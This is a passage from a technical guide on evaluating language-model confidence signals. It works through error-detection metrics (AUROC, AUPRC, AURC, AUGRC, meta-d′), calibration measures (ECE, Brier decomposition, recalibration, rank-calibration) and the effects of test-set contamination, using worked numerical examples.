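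In the original example, flagging the low group gives a precision of 160/200 = 0.80 and a recall of 160/305 = 0.525. Adding the middle group gives 0.56 and 0.918, and flagging everything gives 0.305 and 1. So

AUPRC = 0.525 × 0.80 + 0.393 × 0.56 + 0.082 × 0.305 = 0.665.

A useless signal flags correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its precision always equals the error rate. The chance level of AUPRC is therefore 0.305 here, and it changes with accuracy. If 5% of answers were wrong and the six shares stayed fixed, the chance level would be 0.05 and AUPRC would fall to 0.23, but AUROC would still be 0.857.

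The lower figure matters to a human checker, because only 32% of the low-score answers would be wrong instead of 80%, but it isn't evidence of a weaker signal. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, AUPRC rose from 0.434 to 0.916 as the error rate rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

Researchers can also treat correct answers as the class to find. The chance level is then the accuracy, and the same drop in error rate from 30.5% to 5% raises AUPRC from 0.90 to 0.99. Readers need to know which class an AUPRC refers to and how common that class is to interpret it.

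### Count the errors that users accept

A different family of metrics evaluates the model and the signal together. Suppose a user accepts answers in order of score, starting with the highest. Coverage is the share of all answers accepted. Selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and generalized risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all answers. In the original example:

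| Answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 25/500 = 5.0% | 25/1,000 = 2.5% |
| High and middle | 80% | 145/800 = 18.1% | 145/1,000 = 14.5% |
| All | 100% | 305/1,000 = 30.5% | 305/1,000 = 30.5% |

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 1. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the generalized risk instead, which gives AUGRC. Lower values are better for both metrics.

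Excess AURC is meant to remove the influence of accuracy. It subtracts the AURC of a perfect signal for the same answers, which for an error rate e and many answers is

best AURC = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

These are all the metrics for the three versions of the example, with answers inside a score group accepted in random order:

| Metric | Original | 120 low-score errors corrected | 25 high-score errors corrected |
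|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| AUPRC for errors | 0.665 | 0.276 | 0.697 |
| Chance level of AUPRC | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| AURC | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.070 |
| Excess AURC | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| AUGRC | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.058 |

AURC and AUGRC improve in both cases, as they should when a model corrects errors without making new ones. They improve more from 25 high-score corrections than from 120 low-score ones, because users accept high-score errors at most thresholds. An average error in the high group is accepted over 75% of the coverage range, compared with 10% for one in the low group. AUGRC therefore falls by 25 × 0.75 / 1,000 = 0.019 for the high-score corrections and 120 × 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.012 for the low-score ones.

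Excess AURC gets worse after the low-score corrections, much as AUROC does, but it doesn't measure ranking alone either. Galil and colleagues compare two models that give every answer the same score, so both signals are useless. For the model with 20% accuracy, AURC is 0.80 and the best possible value is about 0.48, so the excess is 0.32. For the model with 80% accuracy, the excess is only 0.18. A measure of ranking alone should be the same for both signals, as AUROC is, at 0.5.

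A few errors with very high scores can dominate AURC. Among 1,000 answers, an error ranked first adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error ranked 500th, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had a worse AURC than another despite higher accuracy and better ranking, because a few of its errors were among its most confident predictions. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. For language models, a handful of grading mistakes on confident answers could likewise decide a comparison by AURC.

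Traub and colleagues then compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six, and the rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data. These results don't show how often either metric would disagree with AUROC, or what would happen with language models.

### A weaker signal in a better system

When answers are simply correct or wrong, AUGRC follows directly from AUROC and accuracy (acc):

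AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence score. A perfect signal always gives the wrong answer in a mixed pair the lower score, which reduces AUGRC to half the probability that both answers are wrong.

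Take a base model with an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.8, and an assistant with an accuracy of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.7:

- Base model: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4² / 2 = 0.048 + 0.080 = 0.128
- Assistant: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1² / 2 = 0.027 + 0.005 = 0.032

Averaged over all coverages, users accept 128 errors per 1,000 questions from the base model and 32 from the assistant, even though the assistant's signal is weaker. If AUROC had stayed at 0.8, the assistant's AUGRC would be 0.023, or 23 errors per 1,000 questions. The higher accuracy therefore prevents 105 errors, and the weaker signal adds 9.

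Llama 3 8B shows a similar but smaller effect in Cacioli's TriviaQA results. The signal is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Its AUROC was 0.847 for the base model and 0.833 for the Instruct version, while accuracy rose from 47.8% to 58.4%. By the formula, AUGRC improves from 0.174 to 0.127. Reporting both measures makes it clear that errors became easier to manage after post-training even though the signal had become no better.

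At a single checkpoint, the model's accuracy is the same for all three signals, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. AUGRC also expresses the size of a lead in errors. A lead of 0.05 in AUROC lowers AUGRC by 0.05 × acc × (1 − acc), which is 12 errors per 1,000 questions at 60% accuracy and 4.5 at 90%.

Even at equal accuracy, AURC and AUROC may rank two signals differently when the signals' curves cross. Ding and colleagues prove that one signal's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is also better everywhere.

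### When users need a fixed accuracy or have a second opinion

Averaging over all thresholds suits a benchmark but not every user. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A has the better AUGRC, 0.025 against 0.18 for B. Yet an investor who can skip most stocks but must avoid mistakes should use B, because the 40% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.6 are all correct.

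Such users need to know the largest coverage at which a model still meets their required accuracy. If they require 99%, that coverage is 0% for model A and 40% for model B. Real models can differ in this way too. Among the image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at all coverages below 50%.

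The best choice also depends on who answers the rejected questions. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive the accuracy of a person who follows the model when its confidence is high enough and otherwise keeps their own answer. Their formula assumes that the person knows the best threshold and that confidence has a bell-shaped distribution on the log-odds scale. For a person who is right 75% of the time, it gives these results:

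| Model accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of person and model together |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.90 | 85% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 81% |

The less accurate model is more helpful, because the person can tell from its signal when to ignore it. If the person knew nothing about the subject, they would do best to always follow the model, so only its accuracy would matter. Li and Steyvers also tested 110 people on a task with coloured dots, and people made better decisions when the assistant's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

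### Meta-d′ compares confidence with an ideal observer

When people do better at a task, their confidence tends to be a better guide to which of their answers are right, even if they are no more skilled at judging themselves. Psychologists usually correct for this with *meta-d′*, which applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a statement is true.

The calculation starts with d′, a measure of performance on the task itself:

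d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that it calls true. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If a model calls 84% of true statements true and 16% of false statements true, its d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), which is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

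In the underlying theory, each statement produces a single quantity of internal evidence. The evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false statements and means d′ apart. The observer says "true" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off, and an ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence is from that cut-off. Performance then determines how informative confidence can be. For an observer with no preference for either answer:

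| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

AUROC rises with accuracy here even though all three observers use their evidence perfectly. At low accuracy, many correct answers are lucky guesses, which confidence can't distinguish from errors.

Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer would produce the confidence ratings that we actually see. Dividing by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

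M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

A model has an M-ratio of 0.5 if its d′ is 2 but its confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. Dai and Wang used this ratio to compare rating scales.

Servajean and Servajean applied it to three assistants and three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether someone has removed a "the". The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some of the results:

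| Model | Task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GPT-5's AUROC differs by up to 0.15 between tasks, but its M-ratios don't differ significantly. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has a higher AUROC than Mistral, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, but its lower M-ratio means its confidence reflects less of the evidence available to the model.

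Task performance may not explain all of these differences in AUROC. The models used the full rating scale only on the first task, so ties may have lowered AUROC on the other two. Meta-d′ corrects for much of this because it compares each model with an ideal observer limited to the same few ratings. But a user still can't use those ratings to rank tied answers.

### Where the M-ratio fails

In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) found that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on accuracy, even in studies of human metacognition, the field it comes from. He also found that repeated measurements of the same people agree poorly at the usual numbers of trials. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared the M-ratio with many alternatives and found none clearly better. The five measures in that comparison that don't correct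 for performance all depended strongly on it.

The M-ratio divides by d′, which is close to zero when accuracy is near chance, so small errors are magnified. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a test of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored at roughly 5 bits and at 16 bits. All the d′ values were below 0.9. The M-ratio for arts questions rose from 0.61 to 1.54, moving from the lowest of the four subjects to the highest, while the order of the subjects by AUROC stayed the same. If a change in number format can alter the M-ratio this much, a difference in M-ratio between a base model and the assistant trained from it could easily be an artefact too.

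d′ is hard to estimate when accuracy is near perfect because it then depends on a handful of errors. With 500 true statements, going from one miss to two lowers z(hit rate) from 2.88 to 2.65. With no misses, z(hit rate) is infinite unless researchers apply a correction. Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences for the task where d′ exceeded 3.

Free-text answers pose a more basic problem because a question like "Which country is Hungerford in?" has no pair of alternatives, and so no hit rate or false-alarm rate of the kind d′ requires. Some researchers substitute "correct" and "wrong" for the two alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction.

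Cacioli used this method in early versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and withdrew it. The differences it showed between models mostly reflected whether correct or wrong answers had the wider spread of scores. The quantisation study has the same flaw, since it also uses trivia questions with free-text answers. Its unstable ratios may come from the misapplied formula as well as from the low d′.

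The M-ratio also assumes that confidence is based on the same evidence as the answer. A probe trained on thousands of graded answers could use other information, which could raise the ratio above 1. So the M-ratio is best used only for verbal confidence on two-option questions where accuracy is well away from both 50% and 100%.

### Other corrections for free-text answers

For free-text answers, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask models in a separate conversation whether they know the answer, then compute z(share of "yes" on questions answered correctly) − z(share of "yes" on questions answered wrongly). This corrects for a habit of saying "yes". Gemini 3 Flash said "yes" 96% of the time, and its replies matched whether it answered correctly on 91% of questions, compared with 85% for GPT 5.2. But it scored only 0.68 on the corrected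 measure, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2. The measure doesn't account for task difficulty, so, like AUROC, it can change when different errors remain.

Cacioli instead uses normalised information:

normalised information = I(correctness; score) / H(correctness).

H is the uncertainty about whether a random answer is correct, measured as entropy, and I is how much knowing the score reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The measure doesn't assume normal distributions or require a pair of alternatives. It also ignores direction, so a signal that gives wrong answers the highest scores can do as well as one that gives them the lowest.

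In the original example, H is 0.887 bits and the scores remove 0.308 bits, so normalised information is 0.35. After the low-score corrections, H falls to 0.691 bits but the scores remove only 0.112, so normalised information falls to 0.16. After the high-score corrections, it rises to 0.49. It moves in the same direction as AUROC in both cases because dividing by H adjusts for the number of errors, not for which errors remain. H hardly changes between accuracies of about 48% and 63%, as in Cacioli's four models, so the adjustment makes almost no difference there.

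### Which metric answers which question

For free-text questions at two checkpoints, a sensible minimum is the accuracy, the AUROC of each signal on all answers, its AUROC on answers with unchanged labels, and AUGRC. The other metrics are worth adding when someone needs the answer to their particular question:

| Question | Metric | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which signal best separates this checkpoint's correct and wrong answers? | AUROC | Depends on which errors the checkpoint makes |
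| Did a signal change on questions that stayed right or stayed wrong? | AUROC on answers with unchanged labels | Leaves out corrected and newly wrong answers |
| How many flagged answers will really be wrong? | Precision at the chosen threshold, or AUPRC for all thresholds | Chance level equals the error rate |
| Which model and signal together let the fewest errors through? | AUGRC | A gain may come entirely from accuracy |
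| Which combination is best if errors at the top of the ranking are especially costly? | AURC | A few wrong labels can decide the result |
| How many questions can a system answer at a required accuracy? | Largest coverage at that accuracy | Applies only to that requirement |
| How much of the evidence behind a two-option answer does confidence use? | M-ratio | Unreliable near 50% or 100% accuracy, and unsuitable for free text |
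| How much does a score reduce uncertainty about correctness? | Normalised information | Ignores direction and depends on which errors remain |

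## Measure calibration when accuracy has changed

Calibration metrics, unlike AUROC, measure whether answers stated with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. But they change when accuracy changes, even if a checkpoint states the same confidence as the one before it.

### ECE, the Brier score and its three parts

To compute ECE, researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps:

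ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are correct and conf_b their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the label zᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)².

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

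If a signal takes only a few values, its Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability, Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − acc_k)², measures how far each stated value c_k is from the accuracy of the answers that received it. It is 0 for a calibrated signal.
- Resolution, Σ (n_k / N)(acc_k − acc)², measures how much accuracy differs between the values. Higher is better.
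- Uncertainty, acc(1 − acc), depends only on the checkpoint's accuracy. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%.

In the running example of 1,000 answers, uncertainty is 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212. The other parts depend on the confidence given to the high, middle and low groups:

| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 60%, 20% | 0 | 0.084 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.857 |
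| 99%, 90%, 80% | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.857 |
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 0.003 | 0 | 0.215 | 0.055 | 0.5 |

The constant 75% has a better ECE and Brier score than the overconfident signal above it, although it can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

### A model that always says 95%

Now take a base model with 60% accuracy and an assistant with 93%, both of which give every answer a confidence of 95%:

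| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.363 | 0.066 |
| Reliability | 0.123 | 0.0004 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.065 |
| Brier skill score | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The assistant's 95% confidence is much closer to its actual accuracy, which benefits users. But its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. More than half of the improvement in the Brier score, 0.175 of 0.297, comes from the uncertainty term, which does not depend on confidence.

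*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rain forest, where a forecaster can get a good Brier score by predicting a 95% chance of rain every day. The usual remedy is the Brier skill score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also uses for forecasts of real events. It compares the signal with a constant forecast of the average, here the checkpoint's own accuracy:

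skill = 1 − Brier / [acc(1 − acc)] = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

A perfect signal scores 1, and a constant forecast of the checkpoint's accuracy scores 0. Both checkpoints in the table score below 0, so their signals did worse than the constant forecast.

The skill score can also distinguish between models with equal Brier scores. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and recorded their stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, but their accuracies were 76.0% and 82.7%. These give skill scores of about 0.44 and 0.28, so Claude's stated confidence was a larger improvement over using the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

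But the skill score also depends on accuracy. In the table, it rose from −0.51 to −0.01 with no change in stated confidence. This dependence remains even with perfect calibration. If the running example's accuracy rose to 95% while the score distributions for correct and wrong answers did not change, the calibrated signal's skill score would fall from 0.40 to 0.16, although its AUROC would stay the same.

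### Reweighting answers to match accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy affects such comparisons. It compared small models with large ones, and reasoning modes with ordinary ones, on five datasets. Across 40 comparisons, the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in accuracy, and the more accurate model usually looked better calibrated.

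Their default remedy gives new weights to the answers of the more accurate model, A, so that its weighted accuracy matches that of the other model, B:

weight of a correct answer = acc_B / acc_A; weight of a wrong answer = (1 − acc_B) / (1 − acc_A).

For the assistant above, these are 0.60/0.93 = 0.65 and 0.40/0.07 = 5.7. Its ECE then rises to 0.35, matching the base model's, as it should, because the two have identical confidence. Yang and colleagues tried two other controls. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and the other has each model rate both models' answers. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of the three controls reversed the ECE ranking.

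Some of those reversals may come from the controls themselves. Suppose the running example's accuracy rises to 95% as before, and the model raises its three confidences to 99.4%, 92.6% and 67.6%, so that it is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 69.5% makes the three groups 95%, 60% and 20% correct again, which raises its ECE from 0 to 0.21. An equally well calibrated base model would keep an ECE of 0 and appear better. Reweighting therefore penalises a model for becoming more confident with good reason. Keeping only shared outcomes can have a similar effect, because it also changes how often answers at each confidence level are correct.

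Reweighting can therefore show whether confidence changed within the correct answers or within the wrong ones, but it doesn't measure whether answers given 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. A simpler check is to report the average confidence in correct and in wrong answers separately for both checkpoints. For the model that always assigns 95% confidence, all four averages are 95%.

### Why raw calibration can't rank the three signals

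Even at a single checkpoint, the three signals don't start on equal terms:

- A logistic-regression probe learns from graded answers to similar questions, so its outputs have already been fitted to the observed share of correct answers.
- Agreement among samples is not a probability of being correct, and it changes with the sampling temperature even though the greedy answer doesn't. Entropy can even exceed 1.
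- Verbal confidence clusters on a few round numbers, and the chat template can shift its ECE, as the three-arm study found.

Comparing raw scores mostly favors the signal that was fitted to labels. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), the verbal confidence of Olmo 3 7B Instruct had an ECE of 0.322 on one test set, compared with 0.031 for a linear probe. Fitting verbal confidence to labels as well reduced its ECE to 0.038, which removed nearly all of the probe's advantage.

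The ranking of signals can also depend on the metric. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had the best Brier score both before recalibration (0.198) and after it. But after recalibration, scores based on the model's outputs had ECEs of 0.016 to 0.037, generally lower than those of the probes.

### Recalibrate every signal at every checkpoint

Recalibration turns a score s into a probability p with a function fitted to held-out labels. The most common function is Platt scaling, a logistic regression with a slope a and an intercept b:

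p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).

If s is the share of agreeing samples and the fit gives a = 4 and b = −2, full agreement becomes a probability of 0.88, a share of 0.7 becomes 0.69 and a share of 0.3 becomes 0.31. When s is already a probability, researchers usually convert it to log-odds first. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so they need to cap it at, say, 99.5% and use the same cap everywhere.

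Platt scaling is a sensible default because it has only two parameters to estimate. The main alternative, isotonic regression, fits a non-decreasing step function and needs more data. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared four methods on verbal confidence, token probabilities and a semantic measure. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, while isotonic regression was unstable on small calibration sets. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Smooth logistic functions did best, and binning methods often improved ECE while making the predictions worse overall. The experiments didn't include language models.

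A fair procedure uses three separate sets of questions: one to train the probe, one to recalibrate and one to test. The recalibration questions should be the same for all signals and checkpoints. They should not include the probe's training questions, because a probe looks more accurate on those than it is on new ones. The recalibration function has to be refitted at each checkpoint, because one fitted to the base model above would turn "95%" into 60%, far too low for the assistant.

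As in probe training, errors are scarce at accurate checkpoints. A checkpoint with 95% accuracy makes only about 10 errors on 200 labeled examples, which is too few to estimate the slope well. The size of the labeled set should therefore depend on the most accurate checkpoint.

### What recalibration removes and what it leaves

Recalibration removes general overconfidence and differences in scale, which can account for what looks like a large loss of calibration. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied a 135-million-parameter model whose ECE on yes-or-no questions rose by 0.154 when they stored its weights with 4 bits instead of 16. In both versions, the model's probability of "Yes" barely separated the two answers (AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55). But its share of "Yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, when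 the correct share was 62%. Adding one constant to the log-odds of "Yes", fitted on other questions, turned the increase in ECE into a decrease of 0.031.

Recalibration can't make a score more informative. Berta and colleagues divide the expected Brier score into calibration error and refinement error, which is uncertainty minus resolution in the terms used here. Applying a function to the score can't reduce the refinement error, and can increase it if different scores become equal. At one checkpoint, uncertainty is the same for all three signals, so once recalibration has brought reliability close to 0, ranking them by Brier score is the same as ranking them by resolution. Uncertainty also changes between checkpoints, so a comparison across checkpoints should include reliability, resolution and uncertainty as well as the total Brier score.

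Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged when its slope is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) recalibrated verbal confidence this way, and the slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task. A negative slope would reverse the ranking of the scores and turn an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55, so it's safer to compute AUROC from the raw scores and report the sign of the slope.

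Fitting a separate calibration function to each dataset can also change the AUROC of the pooled answers. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 239 pairs of scores in which one beat the other on every task. Combining the tasks reversed the order in 66 pairs. Aligning the scores within each task removed all 66 reversals without changing any AUROC within a task. Using one function per signal and checkpoint, and reporting AUROC by dataset, avoids mistaking this effect for a better signal.

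Raw calibration still matters to anyone who shows users a model's stated confidence, so it belongs in the results as a separate row next to the recalibrated figure.

### Bins and small samples

ECE has a bias that can favour one checkpoint or signal over another. Because it adds up absolute gaps, random gaps can't cancel between bins. A perfectly calibrated signal therefore has an ECE above zero in any finite sample. If all its confidences are close to the accuracy and each of ten bins holds a tenth of the answers, the expected ECE is roughly:

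| Accuracy | 200 answers | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.012 |

On 200 answers, the more accurate checkpoint appears better calibrated by 0.04, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Noise of this kind may partly explain the ECEs of 0.07 to 0.09 for several models in the study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, which used 200 questions per run.

ECE also depends on the number of bins in use. A probe's scores may spread over all ten bins, while verbal confidence with three common values fills only three. At 70% accuracy and 200 answers, the expected ECE is about 0.045 with three equally full bins and 0.08 with ten. Verbal confidence would look better calibrated than the probe only because it fills fewer bins.

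Wide bins cause the opposite problem by hiding real errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and 89% accuracy, and the other half have 89% confidence and 81% accuracy. Both averages are 85%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derived an optimal number from upper bounds on the bias, both for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of answers. For a related squared measure, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias becomes negligible only if there are few bins relative to the number of answers.

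Using the same number of answers and the same binning rule everywhere removes part of the problem. To estimate the rest, researchers can simulate correctness labels from each signal's confidences, so that an answer with 80% confidence is labeled correct with 80% probability, and compute ECE on the simulated labels. The average over many simulations is the ECE a perfectly calibrated signal would be expected to have with those confidences. A measured ECE is weak evidence of miscalibration unless it is clearly higher than this average.

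### Rank-calibration for scores without a common scale

Another way to compare signals on different scales is to use only the ranks of their scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a signal rank-calibrated if higher confidence always goes with higher expected accuracy. Their rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between a score's rank by confidence and its rank by expected accuracy, with both ranks written as fractions from 0 to 1.

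Rank-calibration error (RCE) can be estimated by sorting the answers by confidence score into bins of equal size and comparing each bin's rank by confidence with its rank by accuracy. Suppose five bins, from lowest to highest confidence, have accuracies of 20%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90%. The second and third bins are in the wrong order, so each is one place from its proper rank. The largest possible distance is four places, so each has a gap of 1/4, or 0.25. The other three bins have no gap, so RCE, the average gap, is (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.10.

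RCE works for entropy and raw probe scores as well as for percentages, and stretching the scale doesn't change it. Huang and colleagues also prove that it can take any value up to 0.5 alongside any ECE up to 0.5, so neither measure can replace the other. They used RCE to compare semantic entropy with the log-probability of the answer in Llama 2 7B Chat. With a temperature of 1 and ROUGE-L as the grader, log-probability had the lower RCE on questions about a given text (0.053 against 0.210) and the higher RCE on open questions (0.211 against 0.069). ROUGE-L has a length bias, so the sizes of these gaps may be unreliable.

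RCE is seriously limited as a way to choose an error signal because it ignores how far apart the bins' accuracies are. Bins with accuracies of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% give a perfect RCE of 0, just like bins with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, even though the first signal is almost useless for detecting errors. Small samples also affect RCE. A completely uninformative continuous score has a true RCE of 0.5, but with ten bins whose accuracies differ only by chance, the estimate averages about 0.37. RCE is a useful check for scores that rise and fall in the wrong places, but it can't replace AUROC.

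### When calibration improves and ranking gets worse

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compare Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a variant trained with RLHF. They report that calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325 after RLHF, but ranking worsened, with AUROC dropping from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

The test used 200 questions from SimpleQA. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and had another model group them by meaning. They measured confidence in an answer as the share of samples that agreed with it, rather than asking the model to state its confidence. They measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy over 20 bins, which gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does.

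The result is possible, as the constant 75% in the running example shows, but it's weak evidence about RLHF. The paper's full results list the "before" figures, 0.365 and 0.591, under Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a different release that is already an assistant. The paper gives no accuracies for either model, so a rise in accuracy could explain the better calibration. The researchers also dropped refusals, which may have left different questions for each model. If each model answered about 40 of the 200 questions correctly, each AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the fall of 0.093 could be due to chance.

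Other results in the same study show more clearly that a signal can be better at detecting errors but worse calibrated. With the same measure of consistency, Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.737 and a calibration error of 0.507, while Llama 3 8B had 0.558 and 0.271. Gemma's consistency was better at identifying wrong answers, but it was further than Llama's from the actual share of correct answers. For verbal confidence, Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of exactly 0 because it answered every question incorrectly and apparently stated a confidence of 0 each time.

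## Check whether test questions were in the training data

A later checkpoint may also get more questions right because its training data included them. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and a question found there is called exposed. Exposure raises accuracy and can change the three signals' scores by different amounts.

### How memorisation affects each signal

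If an assistant's training data included the Hungerford question and its answer, we would expect the assistant to answer "England", state high confidence and give the same answer in every sample. Experiments only partly support this.

Training on test questions does seem to raise a model's confidence in its answers to them. In *PaCoST*, Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) fine-tuned two 7B assistants on the answers to 1,000 biology questions released after the models. Both then gave a significantly higher P(True) to their answers to the original questions than to their answers to reworded versions. The difference wasn't significant for 400 questions left out of the fine-tuning, or for the models before fine-tuning, so rewording alone doesn't explain it. But some of the extra confidence was probably justified, since the models should also have got more of the original questions right. The test doesn't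 show whether confidence became better or worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

The evidence on confidence that models state in words is indirect. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write technical tasks that they could definitely do, then changed the terminology, the language of the instructions and some of the numbers. The models classified 46 to 79% of the altered tasks as beyond their ability. Kale and Nadadur attribute this to memorisation, but they didn't check whether the original tasks were in the training data, and some of the changes may have made the tasks harder.

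The effect on consistency depends on how thoroughly the model has memorised the answer. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) proposed near-identical samples as a sign of contamination. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested this by fine-tuning small models on mathematics problems, some repeated up to ten times. Sela drew 50 samples per problem and measured the share whose wording nearly matched the greedy answer. With ten copies and full fine-tuning, the largest model's average share was 0.34 on exposed problems and zero on others. With a lighter method that trained only 0.2% as many parameters, the share was zero on both, although token probabilities still revealed the exposure. Answers may agree in meaning before they agree in wording, so this measure could miss some of the effect on semantic consistency.

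Memorisation can even lower consistency when answers are long. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell more on longer solutions because each sampled token can depart from the memorised text. If the model samples each memorised token with 99% probability, it reproduces a ten-token answer exactly 90% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. The greedy answer can then be correct while the sampled answers disagree, which gives a correct answer a low consistency score. A more capable model might still reach the right answer after departing from the memorised text.

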